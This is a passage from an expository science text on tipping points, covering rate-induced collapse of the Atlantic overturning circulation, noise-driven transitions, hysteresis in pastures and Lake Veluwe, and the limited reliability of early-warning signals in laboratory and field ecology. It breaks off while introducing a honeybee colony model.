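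In Live Science's *Global Warming Could Fuel 'Compost Bombs'*, the mathematician Sebastian Wieczorek puts the critical rate at about 1°C per decade for peat under an insulating layer of dry moss or lichen. That is roughly three times the present rate of global warming, but the Arctic, where much of the peat lies, is warming faster than average. *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* (2022) models the microbes more realistically and finds critical ranges of warming rates instead of a single critical rate, so the threshold may be less sharp than in the equation above.

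### The Atlantic circulation at three speeds

Climate researchers usually express the risk to the AMOC as a level of warming. A common estimate is that collapse begins at 4°C, with a range from 1.4°C to 8°C. In 1997, Stocker and Schmittner found in a simplified ocean model that a fast rise in carbon dioxide could shut the circulation down when a slower rise did not. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) provides a much more detailed test, using the Community Earth System Model, which simulates the ocean, atmosphere, sea ice and land together.

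Their three main simulations differed only in how fast carbon dioxide rose. Each began from the same pre-industrial climate, with carbon dioxide at 284.7 parts per million (ppm), and raised it linearly to about four times that level.

| Rise in carbon dioxide per year | Length of simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | AMOC still strong at 5.5°C of warming |
| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | Collapse began at 2.02°C |
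| 5.0 ppm | 175 years | Collapse began at 1.99°C |

For comparison, carbon dioxide rose by 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025. The slow run passed through every carbon dioxide level at which the faster runs collapsed, and it stayed close to energy balance, with the planet absorbing only about 0.5 watts per square metre more than it gave off. A strong circulation was therefore possible at those levels, but the circulation in the faster runs did not stay near that state.

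The difference comes from how the warming spreads through the ocean. The AMOC needs surface water in the north that is dense enough to sink. Under slow warming, the surface and the interior became lighter at the same rate, so water could keep sinking. More evaporation made the Atlantic saltier, and therefore denser. Sea ice retreated, which exposed more water to cold air and left less ice to melt into the sinking regions. Around year 770, deep mixing began in the Labrador Sea, where ice had prevented it, and the circulation strengthened. In the faster runs, the surface became lighter much sooner than the interior. Sinking weakened, so less salt arrived from the south, which made the surface water even lighter.

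Van Westen and colleagues reproduced the contrast in a model that divides the Atlantic into five boxes. When warming did not affect the supply of fresh water, 5°C of warming over the northern Atlantic ended the strong circulation, however slowly the warming came. When a warmer ocean received less fresh water, the circulation survived warming of 0.01°C a year but collapsed at 0.05°C a year. Unlike in the equation with r and μ, the fast run crossed a fold, because the ocean had not yet warmed enough to reduce the inflow of fresh water. The strong state would have been stable again later, but the circulation had already collapsed by then.

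The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because it depends on how much fresh water is added to the model. Van Westen and colleagues added 0.45 million cubic metres per second to the North Atlantic throughout their simulations to make the AMOC vulnerable. They regard this as a correction, because models of this kind probably make the AMOC too stable. The circulation in this model has a fold at about 0.5 million cubic metres per second, some 65 times the present melt rate of Greenland's ice sheet. Under one intermediate emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with 0.45 million and recovered with 0.18 million.

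They also ran each speed only once, so their results place the critical rate only between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year and don't show how much chance matters. In *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler climate model ten times under an intermediate scenario, with identical carbon dioxide each time. The AMOC collapsed in some runs and persisted in others, so chance can decide the outcome. In that model, enough carbon dioxide also removes the strong state, at levels that even intermediate scenarios exceed. The two models' results therefore conflict on whether a carbon dioxide threshold exists at all. In most of the other climate models that van Westen and colleagues examined, the deep Atlantic becomes saltier under mild warming, as in their slow run, but the changes are small and one model shows the reverse.

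A warming level may still be a useful guide at present speeds, because doubling the rate of increase from 2.5 to 5.0 ppm a year hardly changed the temperature at which collapse began. Van Westen and colleagues would prefer a limit on the rate of warming and mention 0.29°C per decade. That figure is the average rate that would take the world from 1.5°C today to 2.5°C in 2060, when they estimate that a collapse could begin, and no experiment has shown that the AMOC is safe below it.

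### Watching for a system that falls behind

When a driver changes fast, the most direct warning would be a growing gap between the system and its moving stable state. Measuring that gap requires knowing where the stable state is, and nobody knows this for the AMOC. As a physical substitute, van Westen and colleagues date the start of a collapse to when the surface of the northern Atlantic, which normally loses buoyancy to the air, begins to gain it. In their faster runs, the sinking that the surface can sustain fell almost to zero about a century before the circulation became very weak. Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues (2026), in *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability*, support this choice. They located the unstable state between a strong and a collapsed AMOC in an ocean model and found that the effects of heat and fresh water on surface buoyancy nearly cancel in that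 state. However, their model keeps sea ice and most of the weather fixed, and the indicator marks the beginning of a collapse rather than its approach.

In August 2026, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, proposed a statistical alternative. Koopman theory describes a complicated system by linear rules for quantities computed from its state. The method has four steps:

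1. Choose the quantities, such as recent past values or the outputs of a small neural network, and include the driver among the inputs.
2. Fit a linear rule that predicts their next values from their present ones.
3. Keep only the few most important patterns of change.
4. Track the remaining prediction error, called the residual.

While the system follows its stable state, a few patterns can describe the system and its driver together. When the system falls behind, those patterns no longer describe both, and the residual, which is the part they miss, should rise. Nathaniel and colleagues prove that the residual is at least as large as the part of the stable state's movement that the retained patterns miss, minus an allowance for noise and nonlinear effects. A high residual does not prove that the system has fallen behind, because noise or a poor choice of quantities can also raise it.

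They tested the version with a driver on two simple models with rate-induced tipping and on a two-variable model of the AMOC. Variance and autocorrelation often rose whether or not a run tipped, while the new residual rose much more in runs that did. But in the AMOC model, the two groups of runs differed only in how fast fresh water was added. A method that receives the driver as an input could in principle separate them by that speed alone, whereas variance is calculated without the driver.

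The hardest test used ten runs of a NASA climate model under one emissions scenario. The AMOC stayed fairly strong in eight runs and drifted into a much weaker state in two. In those two, the residual rose around the year 2150, earlier and more clearly than variance or autocorrelation. Nathaniel and colleagues used the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the driver because an earlier study had linked it to the weakening in these same runs. A forecaster would not have had that knowledge, and other choices of driver worked less well. Sea ice also responds to the circulation, so it is not strictly a driver. The result is promising, but it rests on only two tipping runs.

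A rising residual is also hard to interpret without similar runs that did not tip, as Nathaniel and colleagues acknowledge. Modellers can produce such runs for comparison, but people monitoring the real Atlantic cannot.

### How long noise takes to cross a hill

The time that noise takes to carry the ball into another valley depends on the depth of its present valley, ΔV, and on the noise strength σ. For one state variable and fairly weak noise, the average wait is

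(2π/√(k·h)) · e^(2ΔV/σ²)

where k is the recovery rate at the valley floor and h is the rate at which a small displacement from the hilltop grows. The exponential matters far more than the factor in front of it. (Some researchers apply the same reasoning to neural networks, where random batches of training data supply the noise.)

For the pasture with a capacity of 10 at a grazing pressure of 2.2, well below the fold at 2.604, ΔV is 1.09, k is 0.38 and h is 0.29.

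| Noise σ | Average wait for collapse | Chance of collapse within 1,000 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 16 million | 0.006% |
| 0.50 | 117,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.55 | 26,000 | 4% |
| 0.60 | 8,100 | 12% |

Strengthening the noise by 10%, from 0.50 to 0.55, makes collapse more than four times as likely in a given period. The ordinary variance of the vegetation rises by only 21%, which an observer with a short record could easily miss, and its autocorrelation stays the same.

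Even with exact values for ΔV and σ, an observer could calculate only the probability of collapse by a given time. Past noise doesn't affect future noise, so a pasture that has survived 100,000 units of time is no closer to collapse than one that has survived ten. Chekroun and Lucarini therefore use a model to compute the speed of recovery within a valley separately from the rate of escape from it. A single autocorrelation taken from a record that includes jumps would mix the two.

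### Warnings found in hindsight

Records of chance transitions can look as if a warning preceded them. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems whose conditions never changed, picked out the runs that happened to tip, and found that variance and autocorrelation tended to rise beforehand. John Drake suggested that forecasters might use this pattern to predict chance transitions.

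Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, responded by repeatedly simulating a system that cannot tip because it has only one stable state. They selected the runs in which the system strayed unusually far from that state, by about 3.6 standard deviations. Both indicators again tended to rise before the extreme value. The pattern accompanies any large excursion, including those that end with a return to normal, so it cannot be used to predict whether a transition will follow.

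The apparent warning also arrives very late, when the escape is already under way. The wait for a large excursion grows exponentially with the square of its size, but the excursion itself takes about as long as the recovery from it. In their one-valley system, recovering from 3.6 standard deviations to one takes about a quarter of a time unit, in a simulation lasting ten. The signal could still help if the system is slow and people can act fast, but it does not indicate a loss of stability, because none has occurred.

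Studies of past transitions have the same problem. Researchers usually choose a record because it contains a sudden shift, which selects for systems that tipped. A rising trend before the shift is therefore weaker evidence than the same trend in a record chosen without knowing how it ends.

### The abrupt warmings of the last ice age

The longest-running dispute over whether chance or a bifurcation caused a transition concerns the Dansgaard–Oeschger warmings recorded in Greenland ice cores. If a gradual change in ice sheets or sunlight pushed the climate to a fold bifurcation each time, its recovery from small disturbances should have slowed before each warming. No such slowing is expected if random fluctuations caused the warmings while the climate's stability stayed the same.

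Ditlevsen and Johnsen argued in 2010 that noise caused the Greenland warmings. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) summarises their argument that signs of slowing down are very hard to find in the ice cores and that the data do not behave like typical models of an approaching bifurcation. Its own analysis supports them, concluding that the warmings were partly noise-induced and spontaneous. On this reading, monitoring could not have predicted when the next warming would happen.

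Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, came to the opposite conclusion. They considered the events together, which can reveal a trend too weak to see in any single record. They found weak warning signals across the group and judged them most consistent with changing outside conditions and a bifurcation. But this average signal is weaker evidence for a bifurcation than it appears, because lining up many records by their sudden warmings also selects for transitions, and chance escapes could therefore add to the trend if the ice preserves enough detail to show them.

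The absence of a clear signal does not settle the cause either, because a changing driver and noise can both contribute to a collapse. Suppose grazing on the pasture rises from 2.2 to 2.35 while σ stays at 0.5. The recovery rate falls only from 0.38 to 0.30 and lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.68 to 0.74, changes that a short record would hardly show. Yet the average wait for collapse drops from 117,000 units of time to about 1,800. The extra grazing makes collapse far more likely, though its timing still depends on noise. If something similar happened in the ice age, both camps would be partly right, and the ice cores might contain too few events to separate the two contributions. Sixteen years after Ditlevsen and Johnsen's paper, *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) still describes the conclusions of this research as "deeply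 divided".

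## Hysteresis and the difficulty of reversing a shift

Hysteresis means that conditions must return well past the point of collapse before the old state comes back. Easing the grazing a little will therefore not restore a pasture's vegetation, whether a fold, a rapidly changing driver or a run of bad years tipped it.

### The loop in the pasture

In the pasture with a capacity of 10, the equation that put the collapse at c ≈ 2.604, x³ − 5x² + 5 = 0, has a second positive root, x ≈ 1.14, where c ≈ 1.787. There the overgrazed state meets the dividing point and vanishes in turn. Between these two values of c, the amount of vegetation depends on the pasture's past. If grazing changes slowly, first up and then down, the pasture passes through these states:

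| Grazing pressure c | Vegetation while grazing rises | Vegetation while grazing falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 7.88 | 7.88 |
| 1.8 | 7.70 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 0.68 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 0.46 |
| 2.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If a farmer returns grazing to c = 2.5 after the collapse, vegetation settles at 0.46 units, compared with 5.84 units at the same grazing level before the collapse. Grazing must fall 31% below the level that caused the collapse before vegetation recovers, jumping from 1.14 to 7.72 units.

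This happens because a herd takes a larger share of a thin pasture than of a thick one. Per unit of vegetation, the animals eat c·x/(1 + x²), which peaks at c/2 when x = 1. Regrowing vegetation has to get past that point, where it grows by only 0.9 per unit, so it can do so only if c is below about 1.8. A thick pasture with x = 5 loses just 0.19c per unit, which is why it could withstand much heavier grazing.

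The farmer could also reseed the pasture instead of cutting the herd so far. At c = 2.0, reseeding would have to raise the vegetation from 0.68 to above 2.00, but at c = 1.8 only from 1.00 to above 1.30. Combining some herd reduction with some reseeding may therefore be cheaper than either alone. Hastings and colleagues mention a similar case in the sea, where removing sea urchins, which graze on kelp, has helped restore kelp forests in experiments.

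### Delay and permanent loss

Even without hysteresis, a system can stay in a bad condition for a long time. At c = 1.75, the pasture's only stable state is the vegetated one, but vegetation starting at 0.44 takes about 40 time units to regrow to 7, and for about 27 of those it is between 0.5 and 1.5. An observer who stopped watching after 20 time units would find vegetation at 1.2 and might well conclude that the pasture was stuck.

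Delay alone can produce a loop. The pasture with a capacity of 5 never has two stable states, but near c = 1.51 it takes 36 units of time to recover half of a small loss. If grazing rises and falls faster than that, vegetation at a given level of grazing will be lower while grazing is falling than while it is rising. Changing the driver more slowly, or holding it constant and waiting, closes a loop caused by delay but not the loop in the table.

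A shift is truly irreversible when no setting of the driver restores the old state. If the animals eat every plant and no seed blows in, removing the whole herd will not bring the plants back. The extinction of a species is irreversible in the same sense. A cold enough climate could rebuild a lost ice sheet, but that would take many thousands of years of snowfall, so the loss is permanent for any practical purpose.

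### Lake Veluwe

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which covers 30 square kilometres and averages 1.5 metres deep, has one of the longer records of a lake turning turbid and then clear again. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed more than 30 years of this record in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (2007). In 1969, stoneworts, which are large algae that grow on the bottom like plants, still covered a considerable part of the lake, with phosphorus above 0.20 milligrams per litre. They vanished soon afterwards and did not return until around 1990, when phosphorus had dropped below 0.10 milligrams per litre.

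In 1979 the authorities cut the inflow of phosphorus from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, and began flushing the lake in winter. Phosphorus and algae promptly fell to about a quarter of their peaks, but the water stayed murky. Wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up mud that had accumulated during the turbid years. The suspended mud now blocked more than four times as much light as the algae did.

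The stoneworts returned first to the shallowest parts, and for several years the water was clear above them but turbid over the deeper parts. Commercial fishing then reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Stoneworts spread into deeper water, zebra mussels returned and filtered out algae, and from 1996 the whole lake was clear. Dredging and record rain clouded it in 2002, but it cleared again the next year.

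This looks very much like the pasture's loop, though delay could explain part of it. Ibelings and colleagues had to estimate stonewort cover before 1969 from counts of the birds that eat it, and their estimates fall from 60% of the lake in the early 1960s to 10% in 1967. The stoneworts of 1969 may therefore have been a dying remnant rather than a stable state. The effect of removing bream is also hard to isolate, because phosphorus kept falling, to between 0.04 and 0.06 in the clear years. Ibelings and colleagues say that field data alone cannot establish cause and effect.

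Phosphorus stored in the sediment mattered little in Veluwe, partly because of the flushing, but elsewhere it is often a main obstacle to recovery. Hessen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Lake ecosystem tipping points and climate feedbacks*, describe a feedback in which heavy algal growth leads to a loss of oxygen near the bottom, the sediment then releases phosphorus, and the phosphorus feeds more algae. The lake recovers late if the stored phosphorus runs down over the years, but the turbid state can maintain itself if the feedback keeps the release going. In the lake model of *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, clear water often returns only at a lower phosphorus inflow than the level at which it was lost, and both values depend on the type of lake.

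### Do shallow lakes have two stable states at all?

The strongest challenge to the textbook example comes from a study of many more lakes. For *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) collected 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes with a mean depth under three metres, 780 in Denmark and 122 in the United States. They compared phosphorus and nitrogen with chlorophyll, the pigment that indicates how much algae the water holds.

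Single summers scatter so widely that they fit either view. Averaging several years from the same lake should smooth out the effects of a cold winter or a good year for fish, but it should leave two lasting states clearly apart. Davidson and colleagues therefore checked three things as they lengthened the averages from one year to five:

- whether nutrients predict chlorophyll better, which should not happen if lakes follow two different lines;
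- whether the prediction errors split into two groups;
- whether the chlorophyll values themselves split into two groups.

When first tried on simulated lakes, the tests could tell data with two states from data with one. Data from the real lakes resembled the simulations with one state. Among the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus explained 70% of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 83% in the averages. Neither the chlorophyll values nor the errors in predicting them from phosphorus formed two groups.

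Davidson and colleagues accept that plants clear the water and that murky water suppresses plants, but argue that these effects even out over the years and that nutrients decide the long-term outcome. Long-lived fish, buried seeds and altered sediment can delay a lake's response by 10 to 15 years, which would look like hysteresis in a short record. They also point out that when managers remove fish without reducing nutrients, the lake usually turns murky again within five to ten years. Co-author Daniel Graeber, quoted in *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), concludes that only a consistent reduction in nutrient inflow will work. He limits the claim about alternative states to temperate lakes.

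The evidence on fish isn't decisive, because the theory of two states also predicts that the benefit will fade if nutrient levels are too high for the clear state to exist, just as a pasture reseeded at c = 2.7 would collapse again. A good test would be a lake that managers cleared by removing fish at an intermediate nutrient level and then kept at that level for decades.

I would expect the statistical tests to be weakest at those intermediate levels as well.

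In the main simulation, turbid lakes follow a steeper line than clear ones at every nutrient level. In theory, however, both states occur only in the middle of the range, while nutrient-poor lakes are all clear and nutrient-rich lakes are all turbid. Averaging could therefore improve the fit even if lakes in the middle had two states. Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis for a middle range and the pattern largely held, but only 27 lakes there had five-year averages. Their study is good evidence that shallow lakes do not generally have two stable states, but much weaker evidence about any single lake, such as Veluwe.

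Hessen and colleagues respond briefly, acknowledging the challenge and saying that several studies have reported tipping points in lakes, even if these are difficult to detect, but they do not address the three tests. *Foundation species stabilize an alternative eutrophic state in nutrient-disturbed ponds* reports a second, nutrient-rich state in artificial ponds, where experimenters control the nutrients. By contrast, *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes* proposes that one set of long-term relationships, dependent on the nitrogen-to-phosphorus ratio, holds for shallow lakes worldwide.

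### Ocean currents and ice

Evidence for hysteresis in the AMOC comes mostly from models. In the standard experiment, modellers very slowly increase the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic until the circulation collapses, then slowly reduce it. This is a way to find the stable states but a poor simulation of climate change, because the flow can reach many times Greenland's present melt rate, and real meltwater would increase much faster and be accompanied by warming.

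Börner and colleagues used an ocean model that had already gone through such an experiment. They found in 2026 that with no added fresh water, the circulation is stable both at a strong 21 million cubic metres per second and in a collapsed state near zero. Stopping the extra inflow would therefore not restart a collapsed circulation. The strength of a weakened circulation is also a poor guide to whether it will recover. Two runs that began at 7.6 and 7.2 million both dropped below 4 million within five years, but one eventually recovered and the other collapsed. The model's atmosphere cannot respond to the ocean, which might affect where the boundary between recovery and collapse lies.

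The simpler climate model that Börner and colleagues used in 2025 lets ocean, atmosphere and sea ice interact. With carbon dioxide fixed at 360 ppm, the level of 1995, the model's circulation can be either strong or weak, and each state persisted in runs of 4,000 years. The weak state is therefore probably not just a slow recovery. In this model, returning carbon dioxide to its 1995 level after a collapse could leave the circulation weak, although Börner and colleagues warn against treating their simulations as reliable projections.

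In *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) modelled an idealised polar ice cap with an assumed threshold of 2°C of global warming. When warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to settle at 1.5°C, the cap was lost, even though it ended up below the threshold temperature. The model represents warming as stronger sunlight and describes the cap by the latitude of its edge, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate what will happen to the ice in Greenland or Antarctica.

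### Crossing a threshold and coming back

A system stays near its old state for a while after its driver passes a fold, so it can still return if the driver reverses soon enough. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, calculated how soon the driver must reverse.

Take the normal form of the fold, dx/dt = μ − x², and let the driver cross the threshold and return along a parabola:

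μ = s·t² − R

Here R is the greatest distance past the threshold, reached at t = 0, and s measures how sharply the driver turns around. The path x = −√s·t has a rate of change of −√s, while μ − x² equals −R along it, so it solves the equation exactly when R = √s. This path follows the stable state long before the crossing and the unstable state long afterwards, so it is the borderline between recovery and collapse. The driver spends a time t_e = 2√(R/s) past the threshold, and substituting s = R² gives R·t_e² = 4.

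For a fold in any other system, the condition for a safe overshoot is approximately

d·R·t_e² ≤ 16

where d is k² divided by the distance to the threshold, measured just before the threshold. In the normal form d is 4. In the pasture it is about 0.33, so R·t_e² must stay below about 48. Grazing may exceed 2.604 by 0.025 for 44 units of time, or by 0.1 for 22. Halving the time allows four times the excess.

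To save the pasture, the farmer has to keep reducing grazing past the threshold until the dividing point drops below the remaining vegetation. On the borderline path with an excess of 0.1, about 3.7 units of vegetation are left when c returns to the threshold of 2.604. If the farmer then held c at 2.55, where the dividing point is 4.00, the pasture would still collapse.

In 2021, Ritchie and colleagues restated the rule in terms of the recovery time, 1/k, at the level where the driver finally settles. If the driver peaks as far above the threshold as it later settles below it, the overshoot can safely last up to four recovery times. Slow systems can therefore stay past the threshold for much longer. In a simple AMOC model with an assumed threshold of 4°C, warming that peaked at 5°C and took 3,500 years to fall to 1.5°C caused a collapse, while warming that peaked at 6°C and fell to the same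 level in 1,150 years did not. In their models of the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon, an overshoot was safe for only decades or years.

The formula is least reliable for deep overshoots, where people might most want to use it. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) shows that it holds for shallow overshoots, but that the safe time for deeper ones shrinks faster than it predicts. Doubling a shallow excess cuts the safe time by 29%, while doubling a deep one can cut it by up to half. Noise replaces the sharp limit between safe and unsafe overshoots with a range of probabilities. Applying the formula also requires knowing where the threshold is.

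A further difficulty for the AMOC is that the 2021 model makes the inflow of fresh water depend only on the current level of warming, whereas in the simulations of van Westen and colleagues, the speed of warming itself caused the damage. A short, steep overshoot that looks safe in the simple model could therefore be the more dangerous kind in the detailed one.

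## Tests in laboratory populations, lakes and other ecosystems

Because a collapse can be so hard to reverse, an early warning would be very useful to people who manage lakes, fisheries and pastures. Since about 2010, ecologists have tested whether variance and autocorrelation can provide one. The signals usually appear when experimenters drive a population to collapse under controlled conditions, but in ordinary monitoring records they have so far predicted collapses little better than chance.

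### Populations driven to collapse

One of the earliest tests used water fleas, tiny crustaceans that feed on algae. Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gave some laboratory populations less and less food and kept others as a reference under steady conditions. Four indicators showed signs of the approaching bifurcation as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the transition. The reference populations were essential because numbers were still settling down when the food began to decline, which obscured the signal without a comparison.

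The water fleas probably crossed a transcritical bifurcation, at which a population shrinks to zero without a jump. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) instead sought a fold whose position they could measure. They used budding yeast, which breaks down sucrose outside its cells, so each cell benefits from the sucrose its neighbours break down and sparse populations grow more slowly. Every day they moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, they transferred one cell in 750. The dilution factor therefore acts like a death rate, and they used it as the control parameter.

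Dai and colleagues started cultures at many different densities and watched which survived. This let them locate the stable density and the dividing point between survival and extinction at several dilution factors. At factors between 500 and 1,600, a culture survived or died out depending on its starting density. At higher factors, every culture died out.

To look for warning signals, the researchers held the dilution factor constant, let the cultures settle and followed at least 46 of them for five days, then compared the results across dilution factors. Close to the fold, the standard deviation was more than twice as large as far from it. The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals 1/k, rose from less than two days to more than a week. These two results agree well. A rise from two days to a week would mean that k fell by a factor of 3.5, for which the formula σ²/(2k) predicts 3.5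 times the variance, and a doubled standard deviation means four times the variance. Skewness showed no systematic change.

The fluctuations began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000, well before the fold, but the cultures had become vulnerable to shocks at lower factors. Dai and colleagues also exposed some cultures to a day of heavy salt, at dilution factors no higher than 825. Those at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher ones died out. Variance alone would therefore not have warned a manager that a single bad day could already wipe out the population.

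Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, directly measured how fast a culture of cyanobacteria recovered from small disturbances at different light levels. Strong light harms cyanobacteria, but a dense culture shades itself, so thinning it exposes the remaining cells to more light. Above a critical light level, the population collapses. The culture recovered more slowly the closer it was to that level, and autocorrelation rose as well. The researchers could not predict when the collapse would come, because chance played too large a part, and they suggest using the indicators to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

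Early-warning signals can fail even in controlled laboratory experiments. In standard models, an epidemic starts at a transcritical bifurcation, so recovery from small disturbances should slow beforehand. But when Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used rising temperatures to set off an epidemic, the signals did not predict it (*Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*).

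### A lake with an untouched neighbour

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter and colleagues (2011) tested early-warning signals in a whole lake. Peter Lake, in northern Michigan, contained mostly small fish that eat zooplankton. Over three years the team gradually added largemouth bass, which eat the small fish, until the food web reorganised. They also monitored nearby Paul Lake, where bass already dominated, without altering it. Weather would have affected both lakes, so a signal in Peter Lake alone was probably caused by the added bass.

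Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. That lead is less generous than it sounds, because Carpenter and colleagues counted back from the end of the transition, and the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared. The experiment also had only one treated lake and one reference lake, and the evidence for a fold came from models. It is still the best demonstration that the signals can emerge from the noise of a real ecosystem. (In a later experiment, researchers acted on a warning to see whether they could stop a shift.)

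A field study of tidal marshes supports the same conclusion. In *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues (2017) found that marsh plants recover from disturbance more slowly when they spend more time under water. Like the cyanobacteria experiment, the study measured recovery directly.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

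Most ecosystems have no replicates or untouched neighbours for comparison, so researchers have often searched records of past collapses for warning signals in the years before. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* compares this practice to a mistake in a California criminal trial. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. But several people in a city of millions might match, so the chance that a matching person was innocent was not necessarily small. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

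In ecology, the corresponding mistake is to treat the chance of a signal before a collapse as if it were the chance of a collapse after a signal. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 lakes will collapse in the next decade, and that variance and autocorrelation rise in the following numbers of them:

| | Lakes that collapse | Lakes that do not | All lakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both indicators rise | 15 | 196 | 211 |
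| No such rise | 5 | 784 | 789 |

Researchers who study only the 20 collapsed lakes will find the signal in 75% of them and may consider that a success. But of all 1,000 lakes, 211 show the signal and only 15 of those collapse, so a manager who sees it in one lake faces a 7% chance of collapse. That is higher than the 2% chance for a lake picked at random, but far below 75%. The study of the 20 collapsed lakes would have given the same result even if the indicators had also risen in 75% of the surviving lakes, in which case the signal would not help predict collapse.

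The value of an alarm therefore depends on a ratio:

odds of collapse after an alarm = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 20%, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a collapse by 3.75. A record of past collapses can provide only the hit rate.

Selection can inflate the hit rate too, because both indicators tend to rise before collapses that happen purely by chance. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching fold to the records of 266 simulated populations that had died out by chance. The model produced no false alarms, because it tests for a more specific pattern than any rise in variance. They warn that the bias could still affect it.

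Experiments with replicates avoid this bias because researchers can analyse every population, as they did in the yeast study, instead of picking the ones that collapsed. But *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), also by Boettiger and Hastings, shows that variance and autocorrelation can still be unreliable, even when a system approaches its threshold just as the theory assumes.

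### Monitoring records that nobody picked for their collapse

Burthe and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, searched 126 long records from seas and fresh waters for turning points in abundance and for significant rises in variance and autocorrelation. True positives, in which a warning matched a turning point, made up only 9% of cases for variance (16 of 170) and 13% for autocorrelation (19 of 152). About half of the cases were false alarms, and most of the rest were missed turning points.

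These percentages are not accuracy rates, because Burthe and colleagues did not count the cases with neither a warning nor a turning point. Recalculated from their figures for variance, the rates are still poor: about 15% of warnings had a matching turning point, and about 20% of turning points had a warning. But a turning point here is any marked bend in a population's trend, and the theory gives no reason to expect slowing before most of those.

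O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, therefore first asked which shifts looked like critical transitions. They used plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England, Kinneret in Israel and Kasumigaura in Japan, and treated plant and animal plankton separately. To count as a critical transition, a shift had to meet several conditions:

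- plankton density jumped at some point in time;
- it also jumped when they plotted it against a measure of temperature, nitrate and phosphorus;
- the values formed two groups;
- the lake showed some hysteresis, with different densities under the same conditions.

Only four of the 18 plankton communities met these conditions, and the plant and animal plankton never both met them in the same lake. In Lake Washington, for example, the plant plankton went through an apparent critical transition while the animal plankton shifted abruptly without one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that field data cannot establish the mechanism. If nutrients never fell again after a shift, hysteresis could not have been observed, so more than four communities may have gone through critical transitions.

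They then tested five ways of producing a warning on 44 records that approached a critical transition and 242 that did not. Rolling-window methods use the usual sliding window. Expanding-window methods add each new measurement to all the earlier ones and raise an alarm when the indicator crosses a threshold. Both types can use one record or combine several from the same lake, which makes four methods. The fifth was EWSNet, the neural network that Deb and colleagues had trained on simple theoretical models. The table gives the estimated probability of classifying a record correctly, where guessing would give 0.5.

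| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding window, several records | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Expanding window, one record | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Rolling window, one record | close to 0.5 | 0.29 |
| EWSNet | about 0.41 | about 0.41 |

Rolling windows that combined several records did not differ clearly from guessing either. Even the best score is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.87. That score is also a best case, because O'Brien and colleagues removed trends and seasons with whichever method gave the most correct predictions on the lakes with transitions, whereas a manager would have to choose a method before knowing the outcome.

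EWSNet's results show why a hit rate alone can mislead. One version detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data, but it also raised an alarm for 80% of the other records, so its alarm multiplies the odds of a transition by only 1.15. A version trained on rescaled data detected just 12% of the transitions. The most balanced indicator tracked whichever combination of a lake's plankton records had the strongest autocorrelation. In yearly data it detected 70% of transitions and raised false alarms for 48% of the other records, so its alarm multiplies the odds by about 1.5. In the example of the 1,000 lakes, such an alarm would raise the chance of collapse from 2% to 3%.

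### Ten beehives

In a November 2026 study of honeybee colonies, Proverbio and colleagues separate three easily confused questions: whether the system has a transition that slowing should precede, whether the slowing is detectable in the available measurements, and whether detecting it helps predict which colonies will collapse.

For individual bees, a network of known influences on health allows for a fold, but measuring a bee's health reliably means killing it. Proverbio and colleagues therefore turned to the colony. Their simplest model follows H hive bees and F foragers, with N = H + F:

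dH/dt = L·N/(w + N) − H(α − σF/N)

dF/dt = H(α − σF/N) − mF

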